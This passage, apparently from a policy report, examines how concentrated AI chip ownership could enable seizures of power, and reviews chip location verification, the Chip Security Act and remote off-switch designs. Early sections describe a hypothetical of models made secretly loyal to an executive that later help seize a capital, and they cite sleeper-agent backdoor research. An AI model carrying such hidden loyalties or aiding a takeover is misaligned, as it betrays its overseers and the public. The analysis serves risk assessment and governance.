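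Having more AI suppliers could lower or raise the risk that someone takes power. An army that can choose among several suppliers can reject a system that obeys one person too readily. But a president who wants such a system is more likely to find a willing supplier among ten companies than among three.

### Loyalties hidden in training

An AI system could also serve someone secretly. Forethought describes a hypothetical chief executive who has replaced most of his company's engineers with obedient AI. He tells it to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model makes its successors loyal to him too. Years later, an army buys robots that run on one of these successors. The robots pass every test and obey their officers until the executive orders them to seize the capital.

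Planting a hidden loyalty in an AI model is already partly possible. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal appears and then pursue a hidden goal. The researchers knew what they had planted, but an inspector would have to find a loyalty without knowing what activates it, in a model that might be trying to hide it.

Planting a hidden loyalty depends more on access to the training process than on chips, so a small developer could do it too. But concentration makes a hidden loyalty more dangerous. If most of a country's institutions use descendants of one model, a single hidden loyalty could reach all of them. Outsiders would also struggle to detect it if they had no AI of similar ability. Where several developers have similarly capable systems, an army could use one company's systems to inspect and monitor another's.

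### Capabilities that only a few people can use

Holding most of the chips would most directly help a small group gain capabilities that nobody else has, because it could train stronger models and run more copies of them. Exclusive access to superhuman hacking might let the group take over someone else's military robots. If it alone had such capabilities in weapons research, it might design and build its own weapons in secret, since AI and robots could do work that once took thousands of people, any of whom might have revealed the project.

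Giving others access to the model would only partly solve the problem. Forethought warns that access can remain unequal if a few people control the computing power needed to get the best results. In the table above, both owners could have the same model, but one could have ten times as many copies working on a plan.

In 2026, safety concerns narrowed access to some AI capabilities. In April, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, and instead gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but described a practical gain in finding them as less certain. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the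 same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows how much one user with privileged access could do. One researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was proposed as an American standard but not yet in use. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. A small company could have paid for that, so permission to use the model mattered more than a large stock of chips.

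In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause in their joint statement of December 5, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

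Neither case suggests that anyone meant to seize power. A published method for breaking common encryption would help criminals and hostile governments, and Forethought itself recommends giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. Project Glasswing also spread access among many organizations. The agency reportedly requested a narrower arrangement, which would have left a few company employees and one secretive agency to decide what to do with the findings. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because discoveries won't stay within one country or a few companies.

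### A company, a president, or both

No company owns most of the world's AI chips, so a small group could control most of them only by directing several of the largest owners at once. The US government is currently the most likely to manage that, because the five hyperscalers that own 71 percent of the chips are all subject to US law.

A company's leaders control how their models behave and could build in a hidden loyalty, but they have no army or legal authority, and the government can arrest them or cut off their electricity. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars and fills factories with robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of small armed drones. For this to work, the government would have to overlook a huge industrial expansion or fail to understand what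 the factories could make. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic would face another obstacle, because other companies own nearly all the chips they use and could cut off their access.

A head of government already commands soldiers and police, and may be able to claim emergency powers. He lacks frontier AI and the engineers who build it. He could try to get both by merging the leading developers into one national project. This might slow dangerous competition and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But it would also leave the armed forces with a single supplier and nobody equally expert to inspect its systems.

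The company and the head of government acting together are the most dangerous of the three cases, because each could remove the other's obstacle. The company could supply AI without the usual restrictions. The head of government could protect the company from prosecution, put its systems into the army, and press other chip owners to cooperate by threatening to withhold export licenses, which American companies need for many foreign sales.

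A president and a company's chief executive who tried to take power together would have good reason to distrust each other. Once AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever controlled it could discard even their closest allies. A chief executive who understood this might refuse to help the president.

### When governments stop needing their citizens

People could also lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need their taxes, labor and military service. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.

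AI could weaken each of these ties. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century. If their share fell to 10 percent, with the rest going to the owners of AI and other capital, a general strike would threaten about 10 percent of government revenue instead of 60 percent, assuming all income was taxed at the same rate. Automated police would not refuse orders, and they might predict and prevent protests. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws, people might need another AI to understand their own rights.

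Elections could continue through all of this. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, until voters and even the politicians had little influence over important decisions. Officials would have reasons to accept each step, such as lower costs, faster services and the fear of falling behind other countries.

Oil states are a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and has less need to bargain with taxpayers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI by the token, makes the same comparison but says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where public services are extensive and most people live far above that level. The Gulf states are better evidence that a government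 can make its citizens comfortable without giving them much say. But Norway was a firmly established democracy before it found oil, and has remained one.

Norway's experience supports the paper's advice to pass such a tax early, while governments still depend on workers. But the tax would also make governments depend more on AI for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem with redistribution, where the state has economic power over the people it supports, who no longer have any over it because nobody needs their labor. A tax would protect citizens better if the law gave them a direct claim to the money and made that claim hard for officials to withdraw.

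This slower loss of power could happen even if chip ownership were widely spread, since every company and ministry has its own reasons to automate. Concentrated ownership affects who gains from that loss. If five companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have a strong reason to keep them happy. A country with few chips might be even worse off, because its wage taxes would shrink while the profits from AI went to companies abroad.

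### Courts, voters, rivals and staff

Owning many chips doesn't by itself give anyone control of a country. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step between people handing decisions to AI and permanently losing power needs its own evidence. People who delegate a decision may keep the right to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institution that uses it. Their loss of power is permanent only if they have no realistic way to get it back.

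A coup would also require several steps to succeed, but their chances of success would be linked. A group with far better AI than anyone else would find it easier to write the plan, hide it and defeat the people who discovered it. Multiplying the chances as if the steps were independent could therefore make a coup look much less likely than it was. For example, five steps with a 50 percent chance each would give the whole plan about a 3 percent chance by that method.

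Courts can stop a president from taking over an industry. In 1952 President Truman seized American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. But judges have no army, so their rulings work only if presidents, officials and soldiers obey them. Elections also depend on people who count the votes honestly and refuse to serve a loser who won't leave office. If obedient AI replaced those people, the constitution could stop protecting citizens without any change to its text.

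Employees are a strong check as long as a company can't work without them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they used their power to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee him, so staff may not always side with the formal safeguards. AI has since taken over more of their work. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI labor for each workday of human labor by mid-August 2026. People still set the research priorities and judged the results, so they could notice a suspicious project and refuse to help.

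Rival companies can expose an abuse and help those resisting it. Together, the other owners of AI chips have three times Google's computing power, and three American developers have models of similar ability. This check would fail if one developer pulled far ahead of the others, or if the government could give orders to all of them.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* describe how each loss of human influence leads to the next but neglect the organized opposition those losses would provoke. Just as customers withdraw their money when they expect their bank to fail, workers who expect AI to make them powerless may strike or vote for restrictions while they still have influence. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome, since the conflict could itself be very destructive.

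Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to turn public opinion and policy against such restrictions. Much therefore depends on timing, because strikes and protests are strongest while governments and employers still need people, but the harm may not be obvious until they no longer need them.

### Which checks chip controls weaken

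Chip controls mainly weaken foreign developers and smaller foreign companies. With fewer chips, a Chinese developer is less able to build a competing model, inspect American systems for hidden loyalties or help other governments defend their networks. New rulers in Washington could order American chip owners to cut off the smaller foreign companies that rent from them. Open-weight models such as Kimi preserve some of the foreign check on a takeover, but using them to examine other systems on a large scale still takes chips.

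A foreign rival would not reliably protect American democracy. China's government might oppose a group that seized power in Washington, or it might make a deal with that group. Smaller companies in friendly countries would have less to gain from such a deal, but the November rule restricts some of them too.

The controls do not directly affect American courts, elections, soldiers or company staff. The American hyperscalers still compete with one another, and most of the concentration in chip ownership would remain without the controls.

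Foreign governments would also keep some influence, because anyone who seized power in the United States would still depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea for new advanced chips. But cutting off the supply would take time to have an effect, since American data centers could keep using the chips they already had.

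## How a chip's location can be checked from a distance

Tao Burga of the think tank IFP says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after it ships to its first buyer. Location verification is any method for checking that a chip is in the place its export license specifies. The most promising method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message.

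### Timing a signed reply

Brass and Aarne explain the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). It needs trusted servers at known places, called landmarks, and a secret key inside each chip's security hardware. A check has three steps:

1. The chip connects to a landmark, usually through the ordinary processor in the same machine, and the landmark sends it a new random number.
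2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and nobody could have prepared the reply in advance because the number is new.
3. The landmark measures the round-trip time and calculates the farthest away the chip could be.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, or two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. They have to travel both ways, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives a maximum distance of

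*D* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* kilometers.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark. A slow connection can also delay the reply, so the chip could be as close as the next street.

Brass and Aarne give an example with a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a Tokyo data center takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip is within 933 kilometers of Osaka, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the limit is 4,848 kilometers. The owner of this second chip has failed to show that it is in Japan, which is a reason to investigate, but the measurement doesn't establish that the chip is in Shanghai.

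### Narrowing the area

A limit of 1,000 kilometers is sometimes too loose. Beijing is about 950 kilometers from Seoul, so ruling out Beijing from a landmark in Seoul would require a faster reply. A 3-millisecond reply would rule out all of China, though not North Korea.

Using several landmarks also narrows down the chip's location, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles. Suppose two landmarks are 1,500 kilometers apart and each receives a reply in 10 milliseconds. Their circles overlap in a lens-shaped area 500 kilometers wide and about 1,320 kilometers long, which is a seventh of the area of either circle. A third landmark off to one side would reduce the area further.

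Real networks loosen these limits, since data takes indirect routes and waits at junctions. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 kilometers, although the cities are 7,500 kilometers apart. They also report an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far away. By the formula, 356 milliseconds allows a distance of 35,600 kilometers, which is greater than the distance between any two points on Earth, so even an honest owner with a connection that slow could not prove where a chip is.

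*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline with the same title as the IAPS paper, suggests two remedies. Each landmark would use the fastest of about 20 attempts, because congestion only slows messages. The landmarks would also time messages to one another to learn how fast the local network is, then draw circles that contain about 95 percent of the distances measured. These circles would be smaller, but they would no longer be physical limits, and the true distance would exceed the circle's radius about one time in twenty.

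According to the outline, a European test with 80 landmarks was accurate to within about 100 kilometers, and an American test with 450 was similarly accurate. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. Accuracy to within 100 kilometers is enough to tell Japan from China. But Gdansk in Poland is only about that far from Kaliningrad in Russia, so places like these need more landmarks nearby.

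Advanced chips can already prove their identity with a signature, and developers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The demonstration is good evidence that the method needs no new hardware. We can learn much less from it about how often checks would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips, some of whose owners want to falsify the chips' location.

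### How a check can fail

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key it uses to sign replies. Another device could then sign replies from a permitted country while the chip ran somewhere else. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and their prototype did this with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

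Owners might also interfere with the timing. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can add delay but not remove it, so they can only make the possible area suspiciously large. Brass and Aarne are less confident, because some private connections are faster than the public internet and could make a chip seem closer than it is. Assuming that signals travel at the full speed of light, 300 kilometers per millisecond, could guard against this. But it would make every circle 50% wider, and Brass and Aarne think that more than half of the chips near a landmark might then fail the check. An attacker could also take over some of the landmarks.

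A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply. It may have been smuggled, but its owner may also have retired it or may keep it in a secure data center with no internet connection. A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, legally or illegally, those chips will pass every location check.

If a check wrongly failed for 1 percent of 500,000 properly located chips, one round would produce 5,000 false alarms. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce that to fewer than one on average, provided the failures were independent. But a chip with a permanently poor connection would fail every time, so the outline recommends looking at the network's routes before accusing anyone.

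Brass and Aarne compare the method to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled spammers get past it. A cloud company that depends on American suppliers has much more to lose from being caught cheating than a foreign intelligence agency does, but the agency would still have to spend money and effort on the deception.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location check for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on March 26, 2026, that it had advanced the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

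A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), names three acceptable mechanisms: inspections, certification by the owner, and timed replies to a landmark. It also accepts any other method that the Commerce Secretary finds can locate a chip with significant confidence. The three named mechanisms compare roughly as follows:

| Mechanism | Cost | Precision | What the owner has to accept |
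|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Under $1 million for landmarks over several years, by IAPS's estimate | Usually the right country, at best about 20 miles | Regular contact with outside servers |
| On-site inspections | Staff and travel for every site | The exact building, on the day of the visit | Inspectors inside the data center |
| Owner's certification | Mostly record-keeping | As good as the owner's records | Little outside access, but a legal duty to be accurate |

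IAPS's estimate looks reasonable for the landmarks alone. Brass and Aarne tentatively estimate that each one would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so 50 would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years. Chipmakers' software and investigators' salaries would be extra.

Of the three methods, only inspections let an outsider see the chips, and they also work for data centers with no internet connection. But the March 2026 version of the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit, and argues for surprise visits like those nuclear inspectors make. Timed replies and inspections would work better together, since a small agency could first visit the sites where chips failed the timed checks.

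Certification is the least intrusive option, but the July 2025 draft allows it only for companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries, and only if they keep secure, continuous control of the chips. Microsoft could certify the location of chips in its own data center in Brazil, for example, but a French company with a data center there would have to accept inspectors or connect its chips to landmarks.

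Supporters disagree about who would choose the mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks Commerce would, while Dorsey says companies could pick the method that suits them. The bill requires only that each chip have some mechanism, so the answer would depend largely on the rule Commerce wrote.

The original 2025 version of the bill gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement, but the March 2026 version gives it a year. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027. Commerce would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might not take effect until the end of 2030. The Secretary could also decide not to require them, which the original version did not allow.

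The reporting duty has broadened, however. In the July 2025 draft, a license holder had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Under the March 2026 version, companies would have to report whenever a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted. A company could no longer avoid reporting by not looking for evidence, but BIS would also receive reports about many chips whose only problem was a bad connection.

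The Chip Security Act is one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to add to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. It will take effect only if Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

### Whether chipmakers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

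Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, describes Nvidia's view differently. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's inquiry about it.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with what Nvidia has said elsewhere. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The trade group may also have meant something else by "infeasible". Making a chip respond to a landmark is a modest software job, but making the responses reliable enough to support legal penalties in dozens of countries is much harder, and nobody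 appears to have done it yet.

Nvidia already has software that does some location checking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server-reported data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are in authorized places. If each chip counted as one H100, those chips would provide about half a percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

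On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented this as a way to fight smuggling and diversion. Nvidia also created the post of compliance chief, who will report to the board and to chief executive Jensen Huang, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the tracking requirement.

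The announcement came three days before senators questioned Huang about export controls. He had previously said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips, but at the hearing, Faisal reports, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers containing them into China. The new requirement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, since Nvidia now expects its customers to do it. It doesn't show that the tool can catch a smuggler, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether it could.

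### More exports, privacy and other countries' chips

Supporters say location checks would let the United States sell more chips abroad. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which help smugglers. Burga, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, also says that verification avoids the trade-off.

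The argument is strongest for a country such as Malaysia, where BIS requires licenses because it fears diversion. If a Malaysian company could prove its chips hadn't moved, BIS would have much less reason to refuse it a license. But officials wouldn't have to relax anything in return, because the July 2025 draft only suggests faster licensing for chips with stronger mechanisms and calls for recommendations from Commerce on where controls could be loosened. Location checks also wouldn't show who rents the chips, which is the concern behind the November rule on remote access.

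The privacy claim is well supported for the timed reply itself, which reveals which chip replied and how long it took, but nothing about the owner's models or customers. A monitoring tool such as Fleet Intelligence collects more, and performance data could show a supplier how heavily its customers use their chips.

CAIS Action Fund also says that companies, not the government, would check locations. This is only partly reassuring, because the March 2026 version lets Commerce keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Brass and Aarne leave open whether chipmakers or an agency such as BIS should verify locations, and ask what oversight would prevent misuse.

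Whoever held such a record would know a lot about other countries' computing power. Suppose 90,000 H100s registered to a Saudi company began replying from the Riyadh area within a few weeks. American officials could see that the area had gained about enough chips to train a model like Grok 4 in 100 days, even without knowing which building the chips were in. Satellite images could help them find the building. They could use the information to check whether a promise was being kept, to judge how much a government depended on American chips before negotiating with it, or to choose a target for sabotage.

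The record would show more about friendly countries than about China. It would not include Huawei's chips, and smuggled Nvidia chips would appear only as missing. Because the bill covers exports, the record would also leave out chips that never left the United States. The US government could see how much computing power companies in France or Japan had bought from American suppliers, but the French and Japanese governments would get no similar information about data centers in Virginia. Rehman wants the Commerce Department to be required to keep the record because it could later help verify an AI treaty, but the other parties would probably insist that it also cover chips in the United States.

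## Who could switch chips off remotely, and against whom

A location check can show that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working. Stopping it requires a remote disable feature, which lets someone elsewhere shut the chip down or limit what it can do.

An "off" command wouldn't reliably reach a stolen chip, because a smuggler can keep it off the internet. Most proposals would therefore make the chip stop unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run.

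### Offline licensing

The simplest proposal of this kind is offline licensing. Two earlier groups of researchers suggested the idea, and James Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that a chipmaker could install by updating a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. It would work like this:

1. The chip's owner sends the chip's ID number to a regulator and asks for a license.
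2. The regulator writes a small file containing the chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It signs the file with a secret key.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip, which needs no internet connection. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the ID matches its own and that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
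4. The chip records the license number and runs normally, counting down the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another valid license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed. A regulator that stopped renewing such licenses could shut a chip down within days, but one that issued yearly licenses might have to wait a year. Owners could also stockpile licenses, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

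Short-term licenses may be hard to support on existing chips. One secure way to stop an owner from reusing a license is to burn a microscopic fuse for each one, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With weekly licenses, a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out in less than two years.

Someone with physical access to a chip can also attack its firmware, because a sudden change in voltage at the right moment can make some chips accept false firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. Each block would control a necessary part of the chip's work and would need its own license. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

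*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version of licensing in which a chip without a license could keep running at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system, so it proposes slowing chips down by degrees.

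### Chips that enforce rules

Offline licensing controls how long a chip runs, whatever it is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG that could also control what the chip computes. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through it.

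The guarantee processor could block a training run above a certain size unless the model passed a safety test. It could also certify facts, such as that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing how the model works. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing its fuses. The designers keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

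Because AI changes quickly, the rules would need updating. The device might require a newly signed update every three months and stop working without one. Whoever signs the updates could change the rules, or shut the chips down by not signing a new update.

Some rules would be very hard to write as code. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that whether a computation is malicious often depends on how people use the result, which the chip can't observe.

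### What exists in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. The components of an off-switch are much further along than the complete systems:

| Component or system | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure boot, which blocks firmware that the chipmaker hasn't signed | Available on the H100 |
| Counters that record a chip's operations | Available on the H100, but not built to resist tampering |
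| Licenses that unlock features of ordinary processors | A commercial product from Intel |
| Offline licensing and built-in off-switches for AI chips | Designs that still need research and development |
| FlexHEG | A design that still needs research and development |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | A concept with no prototype |

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work began now, most frontier computing would come under the system between 2030 and 2034. A firmware update could arrive sooner, but owners of existing chips would have to install it.

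Cloud companies already use a simpler off-switch routinely. Suspending a customer's account immediately cuts off their access to rented chips. A lock inside the chip would extend this power to chips the customer owns.

### A key held by the manufacturer

Nvidia would be the easiest choice to hold the signing key for its own chips, since it already signs their firmware and has servers that could distribute licenses. But Petrie thinks chipmakers probably shouldn't decide who gets a license, because they have a conflict of interest. Refusing a license could bring bad publicity and anger a customer who spends billions of dollars on chips.

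A foreign buyer would gain little protection from having Nvidia hold the key instead of the US government, because the government could order Nvidia to refuse a license.

### A key held by one government

If the US government held the key, it could switch off a batch of smuggled chips without affecting lawful owners. It could also refuse licenses to a lawful owner during a trade dispute.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. If all other chips needed an American license, the US government could shut down as much as 95 percent of the total. The share within its reach today is already somewhat more than the 71 percent owned by the five American hyperscalers, because some of the smaller owners are American too.

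An off-switch would also act much faster than an export ban. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones for years, but chips that need a weekly license would stop working within days of being refused one. If the law also required licenses for chips at home, a president who wanted to seize power could shut down an uncooperative developer without sending anyone to its data centers.

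*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, explains that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants. Those systems are normally controlled by the people responsible for the plant. A foreign government with a key to switch off chips would not suffer the damage from a mistaken shutdown.

Alternatively, each government could license the chips on its own territory. The French government, rather than the US government, could then shut down a data center in France. But a government that welcomed smuggled chips could license them, which would defeat the purpose of the export controls.

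### A key split among several parties

A chip could require signatures from *k* of *n* parties to keep running. It would then stop if *n* − *k* + 1 of them refused to sign. For example, if it needed four signatures out of five, two refusals would stop it.

A high *k* makes abuse easier, because only a few parties have to refuse to cause a shutdown. A low *k* makes deadlock more likely in an emergency, because a few parties can keep dangerous chips running by continuing to sign. Suppose there are five parties, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of refusing to sign for a bad reason. In a real emergency, each has a 20 percent chance of continuing to sign when it should refuse. If these invented chances are independent, the results are:

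| Signatures needed to keep running | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that a necessary shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Under 0.001% | 67% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 23% | 0.03% |

A three-of-five rule looks best here, but only because the parties act independently. If three of them were close allies that followed the US government's lead, the US could cause a shutdown almost by itself.

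Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for some decisions than for others. Every party would have to sign a change to FlexHEG's rules, so no group could impose a rule that targeted any one party. Fewer signatures would be needed to extend the existing rules, so that a failed negotiation wouldn't shut down every chip. But a party might then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centers. Requiring a majority for an extension would make this harder, though with only three parties, any two could threaten the third.

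A more dangerous possibility is that a state finds a way to unlock its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's. That state would lose nothing, while its rivals would lose most of their computing power. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that fear of a similar one-sided failure could make major states reject the arrangement.

### Buterin's all-or-nothing switch

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that industrial AI chips should run only if they receive weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies couldn't shut off one country's chips while keeping another's running.

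Buterin would support cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He would do so only if he became convinced that legal liability for harm was not enough. Consumer devices would be exempt. He expects any such pause to be temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

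In the example above, requiring all three signatures would give a 14 percent chance of a wrongful shutdown each year. However, a government that persuaded one of the bodies not to sign would also shut down its own country's chips, which gives it a strong reason not to try. This deterrent depends on everyone's chips having the lock. If China used Huawei chips without one, a shutdown would stop American developers but not Chinese ones.

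Buterin's switch also couldn't enforce export controls, because it would treat a smuggled chip in Shenzhen the same as a lawful one in Texas. He intends this, and criticizes export controls for assuming that one side is trustworthy and the other isn't. He would prefer to limit everyone equally.

### One key as a single point of failure

Nvidia opposes all hardware kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that they create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It notes that its chips run medical scanners and air traffic radar as well as AI data centers.

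The damage from an attack depends on whether the attacker copies the key or destroys it. A thief who copied an offline licensing key could issue unlimited licenses, which would let smuggled chips run but wouldn't disable anyone else's. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key could eventually disable every chip that depended on it. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licenses that last long enough for a broken connection to be restored. Extra backups protect against destruction but give thieves more places to steal the key from.

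The signature method could fail too. Petrie suggests using several different methods, some of them resistant to quantum computers. The attack that Anthropic's model found on the HAWK signature scheme is a good reason to follow that advice.

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and few people wanted to buy it. The comparison is imperfect, because a license doesn't give its issuer access to the owner's data. It is stronger as a warning about sales, since customers may reject a product that a foreign government can control, even if it is secure.

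Nvidia's argument also applies partly to the chips it sells now, because someone who stole the company's firmware key might be able to install harmful firmware on them. A licensing system would add another key to protect and give far more people a reason to attack it.

### China's accusation against Nvidia

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, soon after the United States allowed the company to resume sales of its weakened H20 chip to China. *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025) reports that the regulator wanted to know whether the chip had hidden access points. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

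Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered within a week that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber's past work as a US government cybersecurity official, reported in MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), was unlikely to reassure Beijing. The regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia's chips.

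China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the ban isn't evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. But a denial couldn't rule one out, since a buyer can't easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden switch.

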